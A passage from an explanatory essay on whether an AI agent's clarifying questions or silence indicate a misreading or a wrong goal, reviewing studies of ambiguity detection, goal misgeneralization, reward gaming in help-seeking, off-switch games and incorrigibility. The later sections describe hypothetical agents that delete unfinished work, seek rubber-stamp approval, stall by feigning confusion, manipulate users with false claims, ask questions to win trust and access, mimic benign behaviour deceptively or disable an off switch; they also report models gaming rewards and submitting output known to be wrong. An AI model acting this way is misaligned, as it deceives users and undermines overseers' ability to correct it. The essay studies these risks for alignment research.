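| "Delete the stale branches" | Names only | 50% on either reading | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The word "stale" is as ambiguous as before, but the method misses the ambiguity because the agent has too little information for the two readings to lead to different answers.

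The method can detect ambiguity that the agent's ordinary answers hide. An agent that takes "stale" to mean untouched will answer "delete" every time and show no uncertainty. Its answers differ only when the clarifications spell out both readings. This may be why the method did better than simpler ones in Hou and colleagues' tests, which used GPT-3.5 and 200 questions from AmbigQA. They measured how often each method scored an ambiguous question higher than a clear one, where guessing would get 50%. Scoring questions by the spread of the model's ordinary answers got 54.9%. Scoring them by the disagreement between clarified versions got 71.7% when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 89.8% when the clarifications came from the dataset's human annotators.

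The gap between the last two figures shows how much depends on the list of readings. A model that writes its own list can also mistake its ignorance for ambiguity. Programmers often call the main version of a project the "trunk". A model unfamiliar with this term might offer two interpretations of "delete the branches merged into trunk", and the method would classify a clear request as ambiguous. If competent people write the list and find only one reading, the disagreement term must be zero, and any remaining doubt comes from the agent. The agent could still be unsure about the repository rather than the meaning of the words, as with the blind agent.

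Hou and colleagues also measured the ambiguity again after adding a clarification, and it fell sharply. We can run a similar check on an agent that asks a question. If the agent is still unsure what to do after the user answers, the two senses of "stale" were not the only source of its doubt.

### Doubt that a question can remove

Hou and colleagues use the standard names for the two parts of total uncertainty: *aleatoric* for the part caused by ambiguity and *epistemic* for the part caused by missing knowledge. The right information would remove epistemic uncertainty, but no amount of training would reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfectly informed model can't tell which country someone means by "this country".

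Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this distinction breaks down once a system can ask questions. At any given point in a conversation, the user's words so far may leave the meaning of "stale" open, so the uncertainty looks irreducible. But it also looks reducible, because the agent can ask and the user's reply will remove it. They cite a 2009 argument about models in general by two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. On this view, the labels describe what the modeller plans to do, because uncertainty can count as reducible until someone stops trying to reduce it, and becomes reducible again when they think of another question.

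In the branch example, the doubt labelled "irreducible" is actually the easier one to remove. One word from the user settles what "stale" means, whereas the "reducible" doubt about merge status could last as long as the harness has no way to look it up. Asking the user about merge status may not help either, since people usually know what they meant but often don't know the missing facts.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful during training, such as for choosing which examples a model should learn from next. Hou and colleagues' arithmetic is also still valid despite the objection, because it measures how much the answers depend on the interpretation of the request, whatever we call the result. But when an agent asks a question, knowing what would remove its doubt is more informative than knowing whether the doubt is reducible. If only learning the user's intention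 would remove it, the request was ambiguous or incomplete, but if a dictionary would be enough, the agent had trouble reading.

Models sometimes ask clarifying questions without being in doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a model may ask a question it already has the answer to because its training data often contained that question in similar conversations.

### Readings that the model doesn't have

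Whether an ambiguous request makes a system uncertain depends on what information the system has. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about both films has a reason to ask which one the user means, but a model with information about only the 2016 film has just one possible answer.

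Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of valid answers to a question, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. The model should ask if it can give two or more, answer if it can give one, and abstain if it can give none. An earlier paper, *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024), similarly calls a question ambiguous for a model if the model becomes much more certain after rewriting the question more specifically.

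Tang and colleagues estimate a model's set of answers by first asking it six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer on the list, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. The answer stays in the set if the model gives it at least six of the ten times. They tested this on factual questions and database requests with four models, including GPT-5.5. Larger models' sets included more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model's set was missing many of them.

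The two kinds of ambiguity also need different detectors. Several existing methods that other researchers had found good at detecting ambiguity in the question were close to guessing at whether the model itself had more than one answer. The new method did better overall. On the hand-checked questions, it recovered GPT-5.4-mini's set of answers with an F1 of 74, compared with 64 for an adaptation of Hou and colleagues' method. With GPT-5.5, however, the adaptation scored higher, 78 to 69.

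This account explains why an agent can stay silent about an ambiguous request without hiding anything, but it is less suited to deciding when an agent should ask. The model's set of readings leaves out those it recognizes but can't answer, a limitation that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If we applied the rule to the blind agent, which can't act on the merged reading, only the age reading would remain, and the agent would delete all eleven branches without saying anything.

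The model's set also contains only valid answers, so it leaves out any readings the model has invented. Suppose an agent working on a bank's software asks whether "delete the stale branches" refers to the bank's local offices. No programmer would read an instruction about a repository that way, so the question reveals a problem with the reader, even though the request is ambiguous in another way.

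It helps to compare the options in the agent's question with the readings people accept. "Do you mean merged, or merely old?" matches a real ambiguity, and the agent had to know something about branches to ask it. "Could you be more specific?" offers no options to compare, and an agent that understood almost nothing could still ask it. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) faces this problem when scoring clarifying questions, because a good question about a visibly incomplete query may be no more than a general request for detail, whereas ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice calls for specific alternatives.

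### Rewording as a control

Rewording the request is another way to tell whether the doubt comes from the request or from the reader. "Book a table for seven o'clock this evening" and "reserve a table for seven o'clock tonight" both leave out the number of people, so an agent that asks only for that reason should ask equally often with either wording. Suppose it asks in 10% of runs with the first wording and 40% with the second. The missing number can't explain the increase, so the agent must be handling the second wording differently.

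Comparing the original wording with a paraphrase works because a true paraphrase has the same possible readings, each as likely as before. The comparison also cancels out any habit of asking that doesn't depend on the wording, but it needs enough runs. If the agent asks in 4 of 20 runs with one wording and 8 of 20 with the other, the difference could easily be chance. If it asks in 20 of 100 runs with one and 40 of 100 with the other, chance is an unlikely explanation.

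Even if the agent asks questions equally often after each wording, the doubt may still come from the reader, because an agent that doesn't understand table bookings at all might ask every time. Adding a version that includes every important detail, such as "reserve a table for four at seven o'clock tonight", can check for this. If the agent still asks how many people are coming, the request isn't the source of the doubt.

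The control fails if the rewording changes the meaning even slightly. "Book a table for seven this evening" drops only one word from the original, but "seven" could now be the number of guests. A careful agent should ask about this version more often, and the control would wrongly count that against it. Rewording can also make a request less ambiguous. "Delete the old branches" strongly suggests the branches' age rather than whether they have been merged, so an agent that asks fewer questions about it than about "stale" branches hasn't necessarily read it any better.

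Such changes are easy to make by accident. Liu and colleagues machine-translated ambiguous sentences into Yorùbá and back to get close but often imperfect paraphrases. Crowdworkers accepted only 46.7% of these as possible interpretations of the original, compared with 96.7% of the experts' readings. Because the researchers wanted imperfect paraphrases, the lower figure doesn't apply to paraphrases in general, but it does show that a sentence can stay close to the original and still lose its meaning for many readers.

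A better test would have several people list the possible readings of each wording without seeing how the agent responded. Pairs with matching lists would serve as true paraphrases, and the experimenter would also include some wordings that add a reading, like "a table for seven", which could mean seven people or seven o'clock. If the agent asks more often only when a wording adds a reading, it is responding to the request. If it also asks more often after true paraphrases, some of its doubt comes from the wording.

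Hou and colleagues have done part of this with answers instead of questions. They had a model rephrase factual questions and mathematical word problems, pooled the answers to the rephrased versions, and used the total uncertainty in those answers to predict which questions the model would get wrong. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, this method scored 72.3% for the factual questions, compared with 63.8% for the spread of answers to the original wording. The gain for the mathematical problems was small, from 88.2% to 89.7%.

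The same formula could measure sensitivity to wording directly if true paraphrases replaced the clarifications. A perfect reader would give the same mix of answers to every paraphrase, so the disagreement term would be zero. Ten answers per version would produce some disagreement by chance, so the experimenter would also need repeated batches with identical wording for comparison.

None of the studies described here measures how often a system asks clarifying questions across paraphrases of the same request. We therefore don't know how large the effect is in current agents, or how much of it would remain after removing paraphrases that change the meaning.

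## Systems with a wrong goal that still ask questions

Treating a clarifying question as evidence of a misreading assumes that systems with a wrong goal rarely ask questions. This is reasonable for the shrinker, which gains nothing from learning what "stale" means. But a system's wrong goal can be to ask questions, or may require information that only the user has. Training can also reward questions regardless of what the system does afterwards, and a system that plans ahead may find other uses for them. Each of these possibilities makes a question more likely under a wrong goal, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favor of a misreading.

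### When asking is the goal

The language model mentioned earlier, which asked for information it didn't need, was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 to evaluate, along with a user who would supply the missing values on request. Without retraining the model, they gave it a prompt describing a computer system that asks for the values of any unknown variables and gives the result once it has them all. The prompt also contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, so the computer in them always asked two questions and then answered.

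The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. At each point in the dialogue, they measured how likely the model was to continue with "What's", which begins a question, or with "The answer is". Ideally, the model would ask one question for each unknown and then answer.

Gopher did this correctly with one and three unknowns, so it hadn't just learned to ask twice. But it also asked questions when nothing was unknown. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. Given 9 − 8, it asked for the value of 8. Shah and colleagues conclude that its goal was to question the user at least once before answering, rather than the intended goal of evaluating the expression with as little help as possible.

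A model with either goal would ask the same two questions about an expression like *j* + *o* − 6, so those questions aren't evidence of which goal it has. The goals lead to different behavior only when there is nothing to ask. The equivalent for a coding agent would be an instruction that lists the eight branches to delete by name. If the agent still asks which branches the user means, its questions about "stale" are much weaker evidence that it was in doubt.

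Gopher could have had a wrong goal or misread its prompt. The description in the prompt gave it no reason to ask about 6 + 2, but the ten examples fitted "always ask first" just as well as the intended rule. Adding one example with no unknowns might have fixed the problem, which would suggest a misreading. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralization because their definition includes learning from examples in a prompt. Either way, the model asked a question whose answer couldn't help it, and the argument that clarifying questions are evidence of a misreading depends on the assumption that systems don't tend to do this.

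### How training sets the rate

Developers can train a model to ask far more often without changing what else it is trained to do. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) present a training method called CIGAsk in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and apply it mainly to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The model can think, ask the user a question or give its answer. GPT-4o plays the user and is told what the user meant. The main test has 1,952 questions about company finances, some of them ambiguous. For example, one question is about an amount but doesn't give the year, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

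CIGAsk rewards the model for an accurate final answer and adds two rewards about asking. The first resembles the reward that Deng and colleagues gave their clarifier, but it measures how useful the user's reply is by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. A copy of the model, frozen during training, estimates that probability. The second reward depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but it gains nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

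The table shows how often different versions asked clarifying questions. The last column divides the rate for ambiguous requests by the rate for clear ones, which gives the likelihood ratio for an ambiguous request over a clear one. Li and colleagues did not compare misreadings with wrong goals, so the table does not give the likelihood ratio between those two.

| Model and training | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Ratio |
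|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for accuracy only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and usefulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and ambiguity label | 76.3% | 16.7% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all three rewards | 81.3% | 3.1% | 26 |

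Adding both rewards to the accuracy reward made Qwen ask about ambiguous requests ten times as often, but its questions became only slightly better evidence of ambiguity. If about 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in the dataset, roughly 61% of the fully trained Qwen model's questions would concern clear requests, compared with 17% of Gemma's. Models trained with the same rewards can therefore differ greatly in how strongly their questions indicate ambiguity. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

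How often a model asks clarifying questions also depends on the task. The fully trained Qwen model asked them on 26% of the clear financial requests but only 5.6% of the questions in a general trivia test. A developer who measured this rate on one kind of task would misjudge the model's questions on the other.

None of these models had a known wrong goal, but the shrinker could earn these rewards as well as the clarifier's. If the team had merged every spare branch in the training repositories, deleting them all would be correct, so the reward for accuracy would not stop the shrinker from learning to ask questions without learning to use the answers.

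A model that is rewarded too much for asking questions can end up asking instead of doing the task at all. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that take both images and text. The first image usually doesn't show enough to answer the question, for example because blocks hide an object. The model can name the object, say that it doesn't know, or ask for help, such as asking someone to move the blocks. If the request is valid, the model gets a new image.

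The researchers trained two of the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, *r* for a valid request for help and 0 for anything else. Each training example was a single step, so a model with probability *p* of answering correctly earns an average of *p* by answering and *r* by validly asking for help. It therefore does better to ask whenever *p* is less than *r*. If *r* is 0.5, it should ask when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If *r* is 1, it should ask unless it is certain to be right, in which case asking and answering earn the same reward.

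Before training, one of the two models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got 11.0% of the tasks right and made 0.4 requests per task. With *r* at 0.5, it got 37.4% right and made 0.9 requests per task. With *r* at 1, it made 15.1. The effect was especially clear on videos that weren't part of its training, where it could ask to see earlier or later frames. Its accuracy there was 12.4% before training, 55.6% with *r* at 0.75, and 5.4% with *r* at 1, when it made 18.6 requests per task.

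This is specification gaming, because the reward made asking as good as answering. It didn't happen with the other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which went from 4.5% to 40.7% accuracy with *r* at 1 and made only 3.7 requests per task.

Some models ask for help they can't use even without this training. In a closer look at six models, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with useless ones from other tasks, such as a request to rewind the video when the image was a sketch. The three models that seldom asked for help chose the useless requests 60% to 90% less often than they had chosen the useful ones. The three that asked most kept choosing the useless requests. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, had chosen useful requests 37% of the time and chose useless ones 49% of the time. The researchers conclude that these models were avoiding "I do not know" rather than looking for information.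 The models picked from a short list of options, so the result may not apply to questions they write themselves.

The conversation also affects how often a model asks. When the models could see their own earlier steps, the average number of requests rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per task and accuracy fell. In 12.9% of cases, they kept asking until they ran out of steps. An agent may therefore ask another question partly because the conversation already contains several of its own.

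### When the options leave out what the user meant

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the stale branches" and it asks, "Older than 30 days, or 90?" The question looks careful, and the agent needs the answer. Of the eleven branches, four have been untouched for two months and seven for much longer, so the agent will delete all eleven if the user says 30 and only the oldest seven if the user says 90. But by "stale" the user meant merged. The only three unmerged branches are among the oldest seven, so the agent will delete all the unfinished work whichever number the user picks.

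This agent may have a wrong goal that is missing a detail. Perhaps every clean-up task in its training had an age limit that it had to find out, so it learned to remove everything older than the limit. It has a good reason to ask for the limit, because the answer changes what it removes. The premise that a system with a wrong goal gains little from asking fits the shrinker, whose goal needs no input from the user, but not this agent.

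The same problem affects the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an uncertain robot gains by letting a human decide whether to switch it off. The game belongs to a family of models called assistance games, in which a human and a robot both try to maximize the human's utility but only the human knows what it is. Let *U* be the value to the human of the robot's proposed action, E[*U*] the value that the robot expects it to have, and 0 the value of switching off. Without consulting the human, the robot can expect max(E[*U*], 0) at best. Waiting for a rational human's decision gives max(*U*, 0), which is never worse on average:

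E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The value max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

However, these averages are over the robot's own beliefs. If those beliefs leave out what the human actually wants, the inequality still holds for the robot, but the human may get no benefit from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

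*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a wrong model can remove the benefit. In its example, a human recommends actions to a robot. The robot's formula for the human's reward contains one unknown number, *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot can learn about *θ* from the recommendations. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ*, which is either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52*θ*, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about *θ*.

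There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and *θ* is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average, however good the recommendations are. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on.

The human does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the situation where the human can shut it down.

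The faulty robot is uncertain about the human's reward and treats the human's recommendations as evidence, as it should in an assistance game. But its error is about something it is not uncertain about. Carey argues that the theorems guarantee a robot will accept correction only if it is uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that this would take an impractical amount of computation.

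Carey's robot has no reason to ask about *θ*, because it would do the same thing either way. The agent with the age limit does have a reason to ask, but it might be no easier to correct. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility with zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence arrives. If the agent followed this rule strictly and gave "merged" zero probability, it would treat every reply as a clue about the number of days.

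An agent built on a language model can usually understand an unexpected reply, so the user can learn a lot by answering "Neither, I meant the merged ones". An agent that had only misread the word would drop the question about the number of days and look up which branches the team had merged. An agent with a fixed goal of removing old branches would ask about age again or choose a number of days itself.

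Shah and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a system keeps track of every goal that fits its training and defers to people when those goals recommend different actions. In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices, which fit both her real preference for cheap daytime flights and a preference for expensive night flights. An assistant that tracked both possibilities would have a reason to ask her. But this assistant describes flights only by their cost, their number of stops and whether they fly at night, so it would never ask Alice about legroom, even if she cared about it.

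### Questions as part of a plan

A system might also ask a question because asking helps it achieve its own goals. Nothing in the experiments described so far suggests that this happened. The prompt and the reward can explain Gopher's needless question and Qwen's endless requests for help without assuming that either system had a plan. The cases that follow are hypothetical.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why a system might ask questions strategically. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't know to leave a house of cards standing. Language models do know this sort of thing, but she now worries that developers can't reliably turn that knowledge into the system's goal. A system could then pursue something it knows people don't want, which would give it a reason to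 hide what it was doing. A system that doesn't know its goal is wrong has no such reason, so people will have plenty of chances to correct it, provided its training encouraged it to ask for oversight on important decisions.

On this view, a system with a wrong goal might ask questions whether or not it knows that the user doesn't share that goal. If it wrongly believes the user wants every old branch gone, it could openly and sincerely ask for approval to delete them, even though its goal is wrong. A system that knows the user doesn't want this would ask only when the reply was likely to help it pursue its goal.

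A system with a wrong goal may ask a question because it needs permission. Suppose the shrinker can delete merged branches freely but needs approval to delete the others. As before, deleting eight branches is worth 7 to it, deleting eleven is worth 10, and asking subtracts 1. If there is an 80% chance that the user will approve a list of eleven branches without reading it, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 − 1 = 8.4. That is more than 7, so the shrinker asks a question that a misreader could also ask: "These eleven branches look stale. Shall I delete them?"

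A question can also steer the user towards a particular answer. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, an assistant with the intended goal would ask whether she wanted to meet in person or online, but one with the goal of booking restaurants asks whether to book a table at Thai Noodle. When Alice says she would prefer a video call, the assistant reminds her how much she has missed the curry and tells her that vaccinated people can't catch Covid. It had asked the same question about the table before the pandemic, when nobody had any reason to object.

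Dragan gives a similar example in which the restaurant is full. The assistant could say so, but instead it persuades the user to want a different restaurant. The user ends up with a table and gives good feedback, which rewards the persuasion.

An agent that understands an instruction can also pretend to be confused in order to stall. Suppose an agent has the goal of shrinking a repository, and the user tells it to restore the branches it deleted. It could ask which branches, then which version of each, then where to put them. Each question is reasonable, and the repository stays small until the user has answered them all. Any one of these questions would be hard to distinguish from a question asked out of real doubt, but real doubt should diminish as the user answers.

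A system with a wrong goal can also ask questions to gain trust. If developers see clarifying questions as a sign of a good goal and give more access to agents that ask them, a system that knows this has a reason to ask. Suppose access to the rest of the company's code is worth 50 to the shrinker, and asking a sensible question makes it 10 percentage points more likely to get that access. Asking then gains the shrinker 5 on average and loses it only 1.

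The extreme case is a deceptive model that knows people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Shah and colleagues assume that such a model behaves exactly like the intended one during training. It would therefore ask the same questions, so a question would be no evidence about which model the developers had. This assumption is much stronger than the others in this section, because the model must know what a well-intentioned system would ask in every situation that comes up in training.

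### Which features of a question still count

Even a few systems like these can make a question much weaker evidence of a misreading. The likelihood ratio of 5 in the earlier example assumed that agents ask after 25% of misreadings and in 5% of cases with a wrong goal. Suppose instead that 70% of systems with a wrong goal resemble the shrinker and ask 5% of the time, 20% have a goal with a gap in it and ask 60% of the time, and 10% imitate a misreader and ask 25% of the time. With these invented figures, systems with a wrong goal ask 18% of the time overall, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, and a question raises the probability of a misreading from 50% to only 58%.

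What the question asks about can make up for some of this. An agent that only wanted to know the age limit would have no reason to offer "merged" as an option. An agent with a general habit of asking might ask something vaguer, or keep asking when the instruction was clear. But well-aimed questions can also mislead. CIGAsk trains models to ask them, and a strategic system that understands the user could write an excellent one for show.

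A question can guide a decision only if the model asks it before deciding. When Li and colleagues removed the ambiguity reward, about twice as many of the model's questions failed. Often, the model wrote a question and then made up a plausible reply without waiting for the user. A count of clarifying questions would include these, even though they give the user no chance to correct anything.

A system can also ask too late, after it has removed the user's power to stop it. The question may be sincere, but the system isn't letting the user overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar case. If a robot can learn about the human's preferences without relying on the off switch, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can and only then decide what to do.

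How the agent uses the answer is the best evidence of the three, because an agent with a wrong goal would have to sacrifice part of that goal to fake it. If the user says "merged", a misreader deletes eight branches, while the shrinker has to ignore the reply and delete eleven to get the smallest repository. If the user says "old", both delete eleven, so their use of the answer doesn't distinguish them. Obeying the reply is therefore weak evidence unless the reply conflicts with the suspected goal. A deceptive system might still delete only the eight merged branches if it expected someone to check, so developers would learn more from cases where the agent had reason to think nobody would.

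## Why silence does not show a wrong goal

Suppose the agent in the branch example deletes all eleven branches without asking anything. The user may well think that an agent that cared what "stale" meant would have asked.

How much this silence can show depends on how often a system that only misread the request would have asked. Call that rate *a*. The likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong goal is then

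*P*(silent | wrong goal) / *P*(silent | misreading) = *P*(silent | wrong goal) / (1 − *a*).

The numerator is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/(1 − *a*). In the earlier invented example, agents asked after 25% of misreadings, so silence could raise the probability of a wrong goal from 50% to at most 57%, even if agents with wrong goals never asked anything. We can calculate this limit without data on systems with wrong goals, because it depends only on how often ordinary systems ask when they have a reason to. Several research groups have measured something close to that rate.

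### Noticing an ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie published their study in May 2026, but the ten models they tested are older, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The text names two Claude 3.5 models, though one appendix table lists the 4.5 versions. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the dataset whose labels depend on how many answers people could find. Of these, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, then marked which answers contained a clarifying question.

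When they had to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, seven of the ten asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous ones, and the highest rate was 4.9%, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. With *a* at 4.9%, silence could raise the probability of a wrong goal from 50% to only 51%.

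Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". They suggest that it comes from training, because human raters reward answers that look helpful and a model gains nothing by mentioning that a question is ambiguous. They did not test that explanation.

"Knowing" is probably too strong a word, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
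|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-14B called about seven in ten questions ambiguous whether they were or not, so its 69.7% reflects almost no ability to tell the difference. Faulty labels could explain some of these errors, since people may have missed a second answer to a question they thought was clear. But GPT-4o also called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though annotators had written those to have only one answer.

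Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often when the original question was clear than when it was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, asking about 13 clarifying questions for the ambiguous questions and one for the clear ones.

The prompts in the two tests also pushed the models in opposite directions. The judging prompt listed several signs of ambiguity and told the model to give the possible interpretations, while the answering prompt told it to answer. A model might not detect a problem with a question until a prompt tells it to look, and a model that does detect one may still follow the instruction to answer. A wrong answer to a trivia question also does little harm, so an agent that weighed the benefits of asking for clarification against the drawbacks would often answer anyway.

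When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. GPT-4o recognized 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, but more of the clear ones. The passages supplied facts but couldn't show which meaning the user intended. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. If they are right, an agent that has just read a whole repository may be less likely to ask what "stale" means, even though nothing it read explains the word.

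### Silence from agents that can ask

Mistakes matter more in a long task than in a trivia question, so an agent has more reason to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks that are almost impossible to complete without asking. Half are programming tasks, and the other half are questions about a database, which the agent answers by writing an SQL query.

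The researchers started with tasks that the best models could nearly always solve. Annotators then added three to five "blockers" to each task, which are gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. One database question asks about "quick pit stops" without specifying how quick, and another mentions "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. Some blockers are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

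The agents had a tool for asking a human questions, but the answers came from another language model with a list of the blockers. If a question targeted a blocker, the tool returned the missing detail. Otherwise it returned "irrelevant question".

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of the blockers that the agent asks about successfully. Ask-F1 combines the two:

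Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives results for four of the strongest models in early 2026. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | SQL passed with full information | SQL passed when the agent had to ask | SQL blockers found | Programming passed with full information | Programming passed when the agent had to ask | Programming blockers found |
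|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on the SQL tasks, at 62%, but its pass rate still fell from 91% to 38%. That drop overstates how often it stayed silent. It asked an average of 4.5 questions per SQL task and found most of the blockers, but missing one is enough to fail a task. If it had a 62% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in about 15% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. The exact match with its score is partly luck, because some blockers are harder to find than others, but the calculation shows that occasional silence is enough to cause a drop this large.

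Claude therefore often asked about one gap in a task and stayed silent about another. A wrong goal does not easily explain this, since the agent presumably had the same goal throughout. It probably noticed some gaps and missed others. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude only the written description of the SQL tasks, with no access to the database, it found 11% of the blockers instead of 63%. Most of the gaps become visible only when the agent runs into them, and an agent that does the task differently may never do so.

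In some cases, the agent stayed silent after it had noticed a problem. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts into categories. The "alignment" category covers agents that pursue the wrong objective or invent information. Claude had 20 alignment failures on SQL tasks where it could ask questions. In eight of them, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway.

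The same category includes a case in which GPT-5.4 was supposed to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. An agent could do this because it misread the request or because it had a wrong goal. The sorting model categorized cases by what the agent had done, so we can't use the category to tell how often systems with a wrong goal ask questions.

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted an unresolved blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more blockers, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more often. Training on SQL tasks also improved its results on programming tasks, and vice versa.

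The reward did not depend on passing the task, so a model could have earned it while ignoring the answers. Qwen's pass rate still rose, which suggests that it was already inclined to use the answers for the intended task and had lacked only the habit of asking. The evidence is limited, since the researchers tested one model on 30 new tasks of each type.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of six models from 2024 and 2025, measured how well coding agents detect missing information. Each agent received either the full report of a software bug or a short summary without most of the details. The encouragement to ask questions in the prompt ranged from a note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent asked, calculated from the published error rates.

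| Model | Mild prompt, summary | Mild prompt, full report | Strong prompt, summary | Strong prompt, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompt's wording greatly changed most of these rates, and not always in the expected direction. DeepSeek-V2 asked much less often when urged to ask. Llama asked about nearly everything when encouraged, so its questions did not indicate that anything was missing.

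Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the prompts, although it could ask useful ones and use the answers. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory in a separate experiment, Qwen asked about six questions per task, more than any other model, and fixed significantly more bugs than it had without them. Something about its training apparently kept it from asking unless a prompt required it to.

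Qwen was also rigid in how it used what it learned. After a user told it which files needed changing, it often searched the code for them again, and it fixed bugs slightly less often on tasks where it had this information (52%) than on tasks where it did not (55%). Vijayvargiya and colleagues think Qwen was following a fixed routine for this type of bug report, though an observer could easily mistake this for indifference to the user's wishes.

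The rates in the table may be too low for some models, because the researchers looked for questions only in an agent's first three turns. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. An agent that explored the code for four turns before asking would count as silent.

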